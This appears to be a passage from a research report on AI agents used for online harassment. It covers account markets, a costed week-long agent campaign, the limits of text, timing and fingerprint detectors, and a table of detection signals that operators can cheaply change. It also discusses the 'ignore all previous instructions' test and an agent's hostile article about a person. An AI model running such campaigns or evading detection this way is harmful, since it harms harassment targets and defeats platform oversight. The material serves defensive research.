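The prices above are wholesale prices for accounts that may be of little use. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* (2026), a survey of shops that sell ready-made accounts, found one asking $9 for a new X account and $20 for an old one. Older accounts cost more because platforms are more suspicious of new ones. Sellers on the underground markets studied in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) likewise advertise an account's age, its followers and whether those followers are real. DomainTools reports asking prices and did not buy any accounts, so $20 may not be the going rate. Still, the asking price for a supposedly dependable account is several hundred times that of the cheapest, which suggests that the formula can't use a single price for all fake accounts.

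### An inventory of 575,000 accounts

Phone numbers for registering accounts are supplied on an industrial scale. In October 2025 Latvian officers seized 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards from a service that offered numbers from more than 80 countries. Investigators estimate that the service had helped customers create around 50 million accounts, which the police connect with fraud (Latvian State Police, *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru*).

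Meta found another part of the same trade when it disabled more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, most of them dormant, that had been created by script, in bursts, largely in Pakistan. The account names helped expose them, because a program had apparently combined Hindi words in ways a native speaker would be very unlikely to choose.

Meta removed the accounts under its fraud rules and reported them as scam inventory. It inferred from the pattern that the maker was ageing them for later use. It also inferred that one group probably builds such accounts and another deploys them, though it could not rule out a single operator doing both. Meta does not connect any of the accounts with harassment, but a buyer with a grudge could use a dormant account as easily as a scammer could.

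At the average Facebook price in the NATO study, the whole inventory of more than half a million accounts would have been worth only about €50,000, although properly aged accounts would presumably have sold for more. Buying from such a stock also saves an operator months of waiting, which may matter more than the money.

### One week of harassment, priced

Suppose that an operator runs 200 accounts for a week and each posts 20 tailored replies a day to one target. That makes 28,000 replies, nearly as many posts as DFRLab counted from the Moldovan network over about a year. The other assumptions are:

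- A person writes 40 replies an hour, so the job takes 700 hours. This is faster than any worker in Musser's sources.
- The wage is $5 an hour, near the middle of Musser's range. It also fits the 30,000 to 70,000 pesos a month in GMA News' *PHL online troll earns between P30,000-P70,000 a month, leader bares*, which come to roughly $3 to $8 an hour.
- A model reads 2,500 tokens and writes 500 for each reply, 84 million tokens in all, at GPT-6 Luna's prices.
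- A new account costs $8, the price per account when a buyer takes five from the shop in DomainTools' survey, and the platform removes accounts so fast that the operator has to replace each one twice.
- Studying the target and supervising the work takes 70 hours with hired writers and 20 with agents.

| Part of the cost | Hired writers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 accounts | $1,600 | $1,600 |
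| 400 replacements | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| Writing 28,000 replies | $3,500 | $14 |
| Research and supervision | $350 | $100 |
| Total | $8,650 | $4,914 |

The cost of writing falls by more than 99%, but the total cost falls by only 43%, and accounts rise from a little over half of the total to 98%. Choosing a better model does not change these figures much, since the same replies would cost $280 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $1,400 with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's list prices are only a rough guide, because the company might well ban such a customer, and an operator with an open-weight model would pay for hardware instead.

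The account figures are the weakest part of the example. If 600 accounts at ten cents each worked equally well, they would cost $60, and the agents' campaign would cost $174 in total, most of it for supervision. Accounts make up most of the cost only if the operator needs ones that last or the platform removes cheap ones before they can do much.

How long an account lasts matters as much as its price. An $8 account that posts 20 replies a day costs 40 cents a reply if it survives for one day and less than 6 cents if it survives for a week. The text of each reply costs a twentieth of a cent, so the account is the largest expense. A platform that halves how long hostile accounts survive roughly doubles the account cost per reply, however well the agents write.

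Campaigns may come to need even less supervision. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a system in which GPT-4o wrote posts from stored prompts and other software published them on all seven platforms, without human involvement after setup. However, the posts were scheduled and covered harmless subjects. An agent that provokes a real person all week might need more supervision, though its operator might not bother to provide it.

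### Does cheap text mean more harassment?

Generic text was already cheap before language-model agents, so text that costs almost nothing will not necessarily lead to far more abuse. According to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, which draws on an earlier NATO study, €10 could buy 200 fake comments in 2022, including the accounts that posted them. At that rate, 28,000 comments would have cost €1,400, less than the agents in the example. In 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid €121 for 17,442 comments, under a cent each, partly because sellers on Instagram delivered more than three times the number ordered. Sellers can charge so little because they use the same accounts for many customers.

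Attention to the target used to be scarce, because somebody had to read the target's posts, learn who their employer and friends were, notice what upset them, and write replies that fitted. Bought comments involve none of this work. A model can do it for every reply, much as the agent MJ Rathbun did for its one article about Scott Shambaugh. Agents therefore change the cost of persistent, personal abuse in many different voices the most, and the cost of crude flooding much less. The cost of mass reporting changes least, because a false complaint needs an account and hardly any text, although a model can help to invent the evidence.

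Large pile-ons often cost their instigator nothing. Followers write their own insults and use their own accounts, which have years of history and real phones behind them. Such accounts are the most expensive item in the table. Paid trolls also exploit this unpaid participation. One of the Philippine trolls described the method as "I reply sarcastically so they get more emotional when they respond". A person with a large, angry following has little reason to pay for agents, except perhaps to start the argument.

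Propagandists may also ignore cheap tools. Musser recounts that some analysts in the 2010s expected Russia to release a wave of deepfakes, but few appeared for years. Musser suspected that ease of use influenced propagandists more than capability did. If so, agents that anyone can install may matter more than another drop in token prices.

The claim is probably true for one kind of harassment and doubtful for the rest. Testing it properly would require counts of each type of harassment over the months in which model prices fell, because price data alone can show only that a campaign has become affordable.

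### Why a private grudge may gain more than a state

A state that harasses critics has usually paid for the labour already. The "cyber special operations" employed hundreds of people, and replacing some of them with language models might bring savings that nobody was seeking. Musser points out that a bureaucracy that rewards departments for their size could have a reason to avoid the models. Such an organisation may still use them to produce more or to write better in foreign languages, but it could run campaigns without them.

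Suppose someone with a private grudge, but no staff or following, wants ten accounts to each post ten replies a day for a month. Writing the 3,000 replies by hand, at 40 an hour, would take 75 hours, and the writer would have to keep ten voices distinct. Generating the text with GPT-6 Luna would cost $1.50. Ten new accounts at $8 each would cost $80, plus the cost of any replacements. The person also wouldn't need accomplices, who might refuse or tell others about the campaign.

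Lack of skill has been another barrier, and AI may be lowering it. Meta studied people who had tried to misuse its AI models for hacking and found that several could not do basic technical tasks and were relying on the model to compensate. It concluded that AI was bringing in new attackers as well as speeding up experienced ones. The effect may be smaller for harassment, which requires less expertise than hacking, but most people who would like to run ten convincing personas at once still lack the skill to do it.

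Small campaigns are the hardest to deter by raising the price of accounts. If identity checks or more expensive SIM cards added $5 to the cost of each account, an operator with 600 accounts would pay another $3,000, while one with ten would pay another $50.

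## Can the wording of posts give an AI-run account away?

The wording of one short reply is rarely enough to show that a machine wrote it. Twenty or more posts from the same account can give fairly good evidence if the detector was trained on similar text. Even then, the account may not be automated, because a person could have pasted the text in.

### How detectors work

A language model writes by estimating the probability of each possible next token and usually picking a likely one. A likelihood-based test runs a suspect text through a model and measures how predictable each token was. People choose unlikely words more often, so very predictable text looks machine-written. Two widely used tests refine this idea. Fast-DetectGPT compares each token's probability with the average the model expected at that point, and Binoculars compares measurements from two related models. Neither needs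 training examples, but someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as machine-written.

A trained classifier is usually a small language model that developers have fine-tuned on examples of human and machine text. It can pick up clues that nobody thought to list. It also learns the peculiarities of its examples, so it may do much worse on text from a newer model or a different kind of writer.

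Watermarks depend on the company that runs the model. In the common "green list" design, software uses a secret key to mark part of the vocabulary as green before the model picks each token, and nudges the model towards green tokens. Anyone with the key can count them. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the nudge raises the green share of the text to 65%. A 20-token reply would contain about 13 green tokens instead of 10, but a human writer would reach at least 13 by chance about 13% of the time. In 200 tokens, the expected 130 would be more than four standard deviations above the 100 expected by chance.

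When watermarks are used against harassment, removal is a bigger obstacle than text length. Yang and Menczer (2023) point out in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* that whoever runs an open-weight model can remove the watermark. The Chinese "cyber special operations" unit reported using open-weight models.

### Why twenty words are too few

Each token is a noisy clue. Averaging over more tokens reduces the noise, but a test needs four times as much text to halve it. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive the number of tokens that a likelihood test needs:

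*n* = (1/*ρ*) × ((*z*₁*σ*₀ + *z*₂*σ*₁) / (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀))²

Here *μ*₀ and *μ*₁ are the average scores per token for human and machine text, and *σ*₀ and *σ*₁ are the spreads around them. The correction *ρ*, between 0 and 1, accounts for overlapping information in neighbouring tokens. The values *z*₁ and *z*₂ rise as the user demands fewer false alarms and fewer misses. Because the formula squares the gap between the averages, a model whose average is half as far from the human one takes four times as much text to detect. By this formula, the simplest likelihood test would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine text with 5% false alarms, while a twenty-word reply has roughly 25 tokens.

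Janga and Zhan also tested real detectors on passages from Wikipedia, news stories and Amazon reviews, and on text from two small open-weight models. They set a separate threshold for each passage length so that about 5% of human-written passages would trigger a false alarm. The table gives the share of machine-written text that two of the detectors caught.

| Length in tokens | Binoculars | Simple likelihood test |
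|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 5.1% |
| 30 | 15.7% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 36.3% |

At 10 tokens, the simple test flagged a smaller share of machine text than of human text.

Detectors can be even less reliable on short posts because developers usually set thresholds on longer passages. When Janga and Zhan applied a Binoculars threshold from 200-token passages to 10-token ones, the false alarm rate rose from about 7% to 29%. A score averaged over only a few tokens varies widely, so more human writers cross the threshold by chance.

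Adjusting a detector for text length reduces false positives. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors for Kazakh, found that a detector with a default threshold wrongly flagged 26.9% of 50-word human passages. Training on shorter excerpts and fitting the threshold to the length cut this to 1.3%, and the detector still caught 67.3% of machine-written excerpts. Fifty words is long for a reply, though, and in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), missed AI texts were most often 14 words long.

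Trained classifiers can do fairly well on even shorter text. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.88 on texts of 25 to 50 characters. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5. These detectors were trained and tested on academic writing of the same length and kind, so they would probably do worse on other kinds of text.

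### Accuracy on social-media posts

A classifier trained on the right examples can often tell AI writing from human writing, even from a single sentence. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies in the style of real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. A classifier trained on these and on human replies told them apart with at least 85% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to between 70% and 80% when the researchers adjusted the models to sound more like the users.

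Toxicity and emotional tone remained among the best clues after the adjustment. They may be poor clues in a pile-on, where the human replies are also hostile and the operator has presumably prompted the model to write hostile posts.

Defenders also seldom have examples from the attacker's own model. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested how much this matters, using tweets on 11 contested topics such as abortion and Brexit. A classifier trained on GPT-4o's tweets recognised them with 99.9% accuracy. After the researchers trained GPT-4o further on real tweets, even a classifier trained on examples from the new version was only 71.6% accurate. The accuracy of GPTZero, a commercial detector they used unmodified, fell from 94.5% to chance level (49.4%).

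Human readers don't make up for this. The 250 people whom Dawkins and colleagues recruited judged correctly about 61% of the time with ordinary GPT-4o and 54% with the retrained version. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) found that its more than 3,800 human interrogators had more trouble recognising GPT-5's answers than GPT-4's. A target's feeling that a reply "sounds like ChatGPT" is therefore weak evidence that an AI wrote it.

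Comments are harder to judge than opening posts. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tested AI-text detectors on posts and comments written by four models. On posts, Fast-DetectGPT reached AUCs between 0.88 and 0.97. On comments, it reached 0.79 for GPT-4o but only 0.55 to 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2. Binoculars did better on comments, with AUCs from 0.94 for GPT-4o down to 0.70 for GLM-5.2, the newest of the four models. Fast-DetectGPT could not score anything under 200 characters, which ruled out more than half of the real comments in the advice communities and nearly three-quarters in the comparison group.

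Detection improves a great deal when a detector can use many of an account's posts instead of one. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, collected 73,521 real messages from Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages and had two models imitate their writers. Classifiers trained on this material reached an AUC of about 0.97 on similar messages, compared with 0.67 for the detector Binoculars, and 0.91 to 0.92 on messages of up to 50 characters. On tweets from a real botnet, fox8, their AUC was only about 0.72 per message. Averaging the scores of 20 messages from each account raised one classifier's AUC to about 0.97.

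An account that posts 20 replies a day, as in the priced example above, would supply enough text within a day, but an account that sends only one insult never would. Trokhymovych and colleagues also warn that the fox8 accounts were easy to spot by current standards, so a detector that does well on them may perform poorly on newer ones.

### The botnet that posted its own refusals

The fox8 accounts were discovered in 2023 because careless operators let their software post ChatGPT's refusals as tweets. ChatGPT used to answer forbidden requests with a stock refusal containing the words "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer searched for tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 that contained the phrase and found 12,226, posted by 9,112 accounts.

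Most of the accounts that posted refusals were probably innocent. Yang and Menczer checked 100 by hand and judged that 76 belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output. But some of the suspicious ones kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news, which imitated a news outlet. The researchers used those links to identify 1,140 accounts that also followed, retweeted and replied to one another.

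The accounts' recent tweets included 1,205 that gave them away. In about 81% of these, the model declined to write something harmful or hateful. The operator had evidently asked for abuse as well as advertising. But the 81% figure is weak evidence of what the botnet usually posted, because harmless requests rarely produce a refusal.

Yang and Menczer then checked whether existing tools would have found the botnet. Botometer, which rates accounts on their profiles, behaviour and contacts as well as their posts, missed nearly all of it, and so did GPTZero. OpenAI's own text classifier gave the bots somewhat higher scores than people, so the researchers tried it on 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815. They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had scored highly because they had posted only one or two very short tweets. Even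 "thank you" and "amen" scored above the researchers' threshold for a bot. OpenAI later withdrew the classifier as unreliable.

Yang and Menczer expected the refusals that give AI-run accounts away to disappear, because operators would start screening their output or move to open-weight models without safeguards. Twitter also ended free data access for researchers, which made the remaining refusals harder to find. A refusal that appears in a post today is still a useful lead, but searching for them has only caught careless operators.

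### Do agents become easier to recognise over time?

Posts on Chirper.ai, a social network where every user is a language-model agent with a memory of its past posts, became more recognizable as machine-written to a commercial detector over time. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) covers 32,000 agents and 7 million posts on the network between April 2023 and May 2024. Hashemi and Macy ran 100 posts from each day through the detector, and the average probability it gave that a machine had written them rose over the period. They suggest that the agents reinforced one another's style. Connected agents did write increasingly similar posts the longer they stayed connected.

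The Chirper.ai result probably does not carry over to a platform with people on it. Agents on Chirper.ai mostly read each other's posts, whereas an agent that harasses someone reads what people write. Reading human writing could have the opposite effect, since Trokhymovych and colleagues found AI messages slightly harder to detect when the model had seen more of a real user's conversations. The Chirper.ai result also rests on a single detector, and a change in the models behind the agents might have produced the same rise. Even if the result did carry over, a week-long campaign would end long before a drift measured across a year could help detect it.

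### Ordering a suspected bot to drop its instructions

Some users test a suspicious account by telling it to ignore its instructions and do something silly. In a widely shared screenshot, an account that had been posting Russian propaganda responds with a cupcake recipe. *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, a position paper from March 2026, defends this as a peaceful way for ordinary users to expose manipulation. It describes the screenshot as unverified and reports no experiment, so it offers no evidence of how often the trick works.

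If an account produces the recipe, a language model probably read the message and wrote the answer. That is good evidence of automation, although a person might play along as a joke. The reply doesn't identify the operator or show whether the software chose its own target or belongs to a larger campaign.

If an account ignores a message meant to expose a bot, or replies normally, that doesn't prove a person runs it. Many people would ignore such a message. A bot may never read its replies, or its model may not follow the order in the message, and the paper acknowledges that users could then mistake the bot for a real person. Silence would suggest a human only if bots followed the order much more often than people ignored it, and the paper doesn't measure either rate.

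According to the paper, a wrong guess does little harm because it would merely confuse a real person, but the test is riskier for targets. Hui Bo's attackers reportedly used his own replies against him, and a target who sends odd commands to dozens of accounts could give attackers similar material. It would be safer for someone else to run any such test.

### Honest writers who look like machines

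Detectors often flag honest people who have used AI to polish their writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) examined academic abstracts edited with AI in ways that publishing guidelines permit. The commercial detector Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the edited abstracts, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. The detectors missed more than 96% of the AI-written versions that the researchers had disguised. The flags on edited abstracts were correct in that a model had helped with the wording. But a platform that treated such flags as proof of a bot would make false accusations, and would catch more honest users than determined deceivers.

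The objection about non-native speakers is also well founded, although the size of the bias is uncertain. Earlier studies found that detectors flag non-native writers of English more often than native ones, perhaps because simpler sentences and a smaller vocabulary are more predictable. But the two groups may also differ in what they write about. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoided that problem by comparing non-native speakers' manuscripts before and after a human editor corrected them, using 135,389 pairs from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers.

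On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which Park and colleagues treat as human-written, the false-positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. When a person edited the manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT's rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6% and that of MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, so style alone can change whether a detector flags a text. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it could not measure how much worse non-native writers fare. Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts, but these were typically hundreds of words long, and it may not do as well on a twenty-word reply.

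Averaging scores across many posts cancels random errors, but it does not help when a person's ordinary style consistently raises the score. More posts then only make the wrong result look more certain. Such errors could also hurt the people a platform is trying to protect. If an exiled dissident writes in a second language or through a translation tool, attackers could report the account as a bot, and the detector's score could appear to confirm the report.

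### What text evidence can support

Moderators should give little weight to a flag on one short reply. At 20 tokens, the detector Binoculars caught 13% of machine text and wrongly flagged about 5% of human text. If 1% of the replies on a platform are machine-written, a flagged reply has a 2.6% chance of being machine-written. If 30% of the replies in a pile-on are machine-written, the chance is 53%. That chance might justify reviewing the account sooner, but not suspending it. Janga and Zhan advise against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone, and Trokhymovych and colleagues want a person to review every penalty.

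Scores are easier to defend when they describe a group. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* compared how average scores changed across communities, so that a constant bias against some writers cancelled out. It never labelled any single comment as AI-written. An investigator could compare the replies a target received during an attack with those from the month before. A sharp rise in the average score would suggest an influx of machine text without accusing anyone, although an influx of new people with a different style could also shift the average. The rise would not show that the accounts had a common operator. Showing that requires comparing the accounts' writing habits or what their posts mean.

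The pooled score of many posts from one account could justify asking for proof that a person is present, if the developers have tested the detector on similar posts in the same language. The score is more useful alongside other evidence. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a system that runs two text detectors over all of an account's tweets, records the average, the spread, the extremes and the share of high scores, and combines these with behavioural signals. Combining them helps most when the two kinds of evidence err for different reasons. For example, a text detector may mistake someone writing in a second language for a machine, but that person is unlikely to post at regular intervals for 59 hours.

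## Can an account's timing and habits show that an agent runs it?

An account's timing can show that software is posting from it if the record is long and no person could have kept up the pattern. The MJ Rathbun account met that test with 59 hours of steady activity. Most records don't, because an agent that replies to people picks up some of their irregular timing, and an honest person using a scheduling tool can look completely mechanical. Platforms have better evidence because they can also see the device, browser and network connection behind each post. Even that evidence mostly shows that an account is automated, which may be harmless.

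### What an activity log holds

An activity log lists what an account did and when. An investigator can use it to find the time between actions, the account's active hours, how fast it reacts to other people, and the order in which it does things.

An account's active hours are weak evidence of whether an agent runs it. People need sleep, but a team working in shifts can keep an account active all night. An agent that mostly responds to others, as MJ Rathbun often did, will go quiet while those people sleep.

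Reaction speed is more useful against harassment, provided the investigator also considers the reply's length. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs 90 seconds to write 60 words, plus time to read the post. If an account repeatedly answers its target within ten seconds with 60 words that fit the post, nobody is typing those replies as they appear. Speed doesn't help identify an agent when the reply is a three-word insult, because anyone with notifications on can send one that quickly.

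### Measuring regularity

The usual measure of regularity is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of gaps / mean gap

Suppose an account leaves gaps of 30, 31, 29, 30 and 30 minutes between posts. The mean gap is 30 minutes and the standard deviation is about 0.6, so the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is about 0.02. Another account leaves gaps of 2, 5, 90, 3 and 400 minutes. Its mean gap is 100 minutes and its standard deviation is about 154, so its coefficient is about 1.5. An account that posted at random moments would score about 1. Dividing by the mean lets an investigator compare an account that posts hourly with one that posts daily.

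However, a single long gap can change this measure greatly. If a computer crash added one eight-hour gap to the first account's record, the account's coefficient would jump from 0.02 to 1.6.

### Two opposite readings of the same network

Two studies of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, used this measure and drew opposite conclusions from high values.

OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, every four hours or more according to Li (2026) in *The Moltbook Illusion*. An agent left to itself should therefore post regularly, while a person who prompts it at odd moments should break the rhythm. Li measured the coefficient of variation of the time between posts, and treated a value below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% fell below 0.5 and 54.8% were above 1.0. This appears to be the Tsinghua University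 study that Shambaugh cited for the 54% figure. If so, the figure is a share of these accounts, not of the activity on Moltbook, and it depends on the assumption that irregular posting indicates human prompting.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, examined the 100 most active agents that were still active at the end of their 40-day study. They classed 99 of them as irregular, with coefficients above 0.7. They concluded that these accounts were automated because the gaps between actions were too short for a person. Of 545,833 gaps, 26.1% lasted less than a second, and the busiest agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

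| | Li | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Actions counted | Posts only | Posts and comments |
| Accounts | 9,838 with at least five posts | The 100 most active that lasted |
| Gaps under one second | Dropped as duplicates | Kept |
| Usual waking schedule | Every four hours or more | Every 30 minutes by default |
| Reading of a high value | A person is prompting the agent | Software is working in bursts |

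Comments account for much of the disagreement. Suppose an agent runs every 30 minutes and posts three comments six seconds apart. Its gaps repeat as 6 seconds, 6 seconds, and 29 minutes 48 seconds. The schedule is perfectly regular, yet its coefficient of variation is 1.4. Li left comments out because agents often write them in reaction to others, which hides the schedule. That makes sense on Moltbook, but harassment investigators can't do the same, because the abuse is usually in the replies.

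The samples also differ. Zerhoudi and colleagues chose the busiest accounts, so they were likely to find fast scripts, and their result provides little evidence about an agent that posts twice a day. Li's sample is broader but leaves out the 82% of accounts that posted fewer than five times, which would include a disposable account that sends two insults.

Neither study could check its interpretation against accounts whose operators had said how they ran them. Li relied mainly on an outage, after which agents needed new credentials. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, and Li took this to mean that human-operated agents had returned first. But the same paper contradicts this by attributing a rise in regular posting after the restart to autonomous agents, which it says needed no reconfiguration and came back before the people did. Li also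 describes a 44-hour outage whose stated start and end are about 68 hours apart. The paper took less than three weeks from data collection to manuscript, and Li warns that errors may remain.

Timing is also a less reliable signal when the record is short. When Li measured regularity in three-day windows, the share of accounts classed as "autonomous" ranged from 9.2% to 47.9%. Extending the study from ten days to fourteen lowered the share by 4.7 percentage points among accounts already being observed, because some that had looked regular turned out not to be. A defender watching a week-long attack would have to judge accounts from a short record, when this measure is least reliable.

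A very low coefficient over many posts is decent evidence that the account follows a schedule. A high one is almost useless on its own, since prompted agents, scripts that post in bursts and ordinary people can all produce it. The sub-second gaps that Zerhoudi and colleagues found are persuasive, but an investigator can see those without calculating the coefficient.

In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) offers another reading of Moltbook's timestamps and presents three agents with machine signatures that "rule out human puppeteering". As with MJ Rathbun, a timestamp can rule out a person at the keyboard, but someone could still have given the agent its orders beforehand.

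### What an account chooses to do

An investigator can also look at what an account chooses to do, regardless of when. Researchers call this its behavioural policy, the probability that it takes each possible action in each situation. If an account received 20 replies and started a new thread after five of them, its policy includes a 25% chance of starting a thread after a reply.

In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) built such policies for 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation. They defined 12 situations, such as having just received a hostile reply, and six actions, such as starting a thread, answering someone or waiting. Each policy was a table of 72 probabilities, one for each action in each situation, and a classifier learned to separate the Russian accounts' tables from those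 of ordinary users.

On full histories, the best policy method had an F1 score of 94.9%, against 91.2% for a classifier that read the posts. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. The gap was much larger with only three actions per account, where the simplest policy method scored 91.4% and the text classifier 74.2%. The Russian accounts often began by starting several threads in quick succession, which new users tend not to do.

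The elaborate modelling may not be necessary. After ten actions, simple counts of what accounts did and how long they paused scored 89.8%, about the same as the policies. The policies held up well against missing or scrambled data, and the simplest policy still scored 90.9% after the researchers replaced 40% of the actions at random. They did less well on simulated stolen accounts, where an ordinary user's history came before the troll's. When half the history came from the ordinary user, the policy method did no better than a text-based method.

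These scores come from tests in which half the accounts were guilty. With ten actions per account, the best policy method caught 88.8% of the Russian accounts and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the others. If only 1% of accounts on a platform were guilty, fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

A bigger problem for finding AI agents this way is that the classifier learned the habits of one propaganda operation, not those of software. Schneider and colleagues describe the accounts as trolls with human operators. Those habits may also be wrong for harassment. Nearly all of the Russian accounts seldom answered other people's comments, and half spent most of their time starting threads. The classifier consistently missed three accounts that mostly replied. An account that draws its target into an argument, as Hui Bo's attackers reportedly did, would look more like those three than like the other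 96.

### Detectors meet an operation they have not seen

Because all 99 accounts belonged to one operation, *Beyond Content* could not test whether its method works on another. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) ran such a test in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, using 20 campaigns that Twitter had removed between 2018 and 2021. Detectors that used the text of posts, how posts spread, or both had average F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.92 on the state actor they were trained on. On a different actor they scored 0.52 to 0.55, little better than guessing. A classifier that used totals of each account's behaviour fell from 0.83 to 0.44. Behavioural patterns learned from one operator therefore seem to transfer to another no better than wording does.

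Tian and Rizoiu then trained detectors against opponents that adapt. They built simulated agents that chose the emotion, type and timing of each post, and rewarded them for attracting attention, avoiding detection, or both. They trained the agents and detectors alternately, each against the other. A final detector, trained against all the resulting agents from easiest to hardest, scored 0.81 on actors it had never seen, compared with 0.62 for a similar detector trained only on the old campaigns.

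With both detectors set to flag 10% of innocent accounts, the share of accounts detected in an operation by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, rose from 42% to 73%. That is a real improvement, but few platforms could act against one innocent user in ten. The campaigns also predate language-model agents, and the adaptive opponents were simulated.

The simulated agents that sought attention became easier to detect because they learned the fast, emotional retweeting that had exposed earlier campaigns. Propagandists therefore face a trade-off between reaching people and staying hidden. Harassers may not face it, since they need to reach only the person they are insulting, so a detector that relies on this trade-off would probably catch fewer of them.

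*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (2026) proposes looking for accounts with unusual posting times and language, without using labelled campaigns. Its reason is that supervised detectors cannot find new operations, which is too strong a claim given the score of 0.81. An anomaly detector also needs the campaign's accounts to stand out, and they may not do so in a pile-on, where hundreds of real people suddenly behave unusually too.

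### What a platform can see behind the post

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) divides a visitor's fingerprint, the technical details that a website receives with each visit, into three layers. The network layer includes the visitor's IP address and the opening message of the encrypted connection, which lists the options that the visitor's software supports and often reveals which software it is. The HTTP layer consists of the headers sent with each request, including one in which the browser identifies itself. The browser layer consists of details that a script on the page collects, such as screen size, fonts and plugins.

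The researchers set up websites with various defences and sent six AI agents to visit them. Some agents got past every defence, including CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out), but the combined fingerprints still distinguished all six from people and from one another. Features meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to detect, probably because a disguise in one layer can contradict the details in another. Detection may be less accurate on a real platform, which has millions of visitors, some with very unusual computers. In the study, the fingerprints for legitimate visitors came from the researchers' own machines.

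Fingerprints are less useful when an agent works in an ordinary browser on its operator's own computer. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) compared seven browser-driving agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, with 56 students. The agents and students booked a flight, shopped, and wrote a forum post on a test website. A classifier using only browser fingerprints had an F1 score of 0.82 at telling the agents and the students apart. The score was limited partly because three of the agents could share a fingerprint. With typing, scrolling and mouse movement, the classifier scored 0.999. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also fingerprints agents by how they interact with pages, along with the timing of their traffic and details from the network layers.

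The classifier's near-perfect behavioural score fell to 0.80 when Wang and colleagues trained it on shopping and flight booking and tested it on the forum, and to 0.63 on an unfamiliar flight-booking task. Adding the browser fingerprint brought both scores above 0.93. These scores count mistaking one agent for another as an error, so they may understate how well the classifier separated agents from people. But its training data included all seven agents, and the human participants were students, a narrow sample of users. An older person typing with one finger, or someone using dictation or assistive software, might show quite different timing and habits.

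Wang and colleagues also tested the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a website security company, which did much worse. They stopped only one of the seven agents, probably because that agent identifies itself. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) found that three classifiers misclassified between 30.0% and 39.1% of AI agents as human, and that the distinguishing signal came from the software that operates the browser, not from the model's reasoning. A detector of this kind therefore recognises common automation software, which an ordinary script may also use, and an update to that software could suddenly weaken the signal.

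An agent that posts through a platform's API produces no browser signals, such as mouse movements, so the platform has to rely on the access key, the connection and the activity log.

### Which signals are cheap to change

Operators can change some of these signals with almost no effort. Fayolle and colleagues point out that bots easily switch IP addresses and misstate which browser they use. An operator can also change the schedule on which OpenClaw wakes an agent by editing a text file. Other signals are harder to change because they are tied to the account's purpose or because many details must be consistent. The ratings below are a judgement based on the studies above, since none of them measured the effort required of an operator.

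| Signal | Who can see it | Cost of changing it | Innocent accounts that may look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting intervals and active hours | Anyone | Low | Shops and newsrooms that schedule posts; accounts run in shifts |
| Reaction speed | Anyone with both timestamps | Low, but slower replies may lose their place near the top | People with notifications on who write short replies |
| Mix and order of actions | Mostly public | Medium, since it limits what the account can do | New users and people with a single interest |
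| IP address and stated browser | Platform | Low | People who use privacy services |
| Agreement between network, browser and device | Platform | Higher | People with unusual or heavily customised computers |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse movement | Platform, for posts made in a browser | Depends on the automation software | People who paste text or use assistive software |

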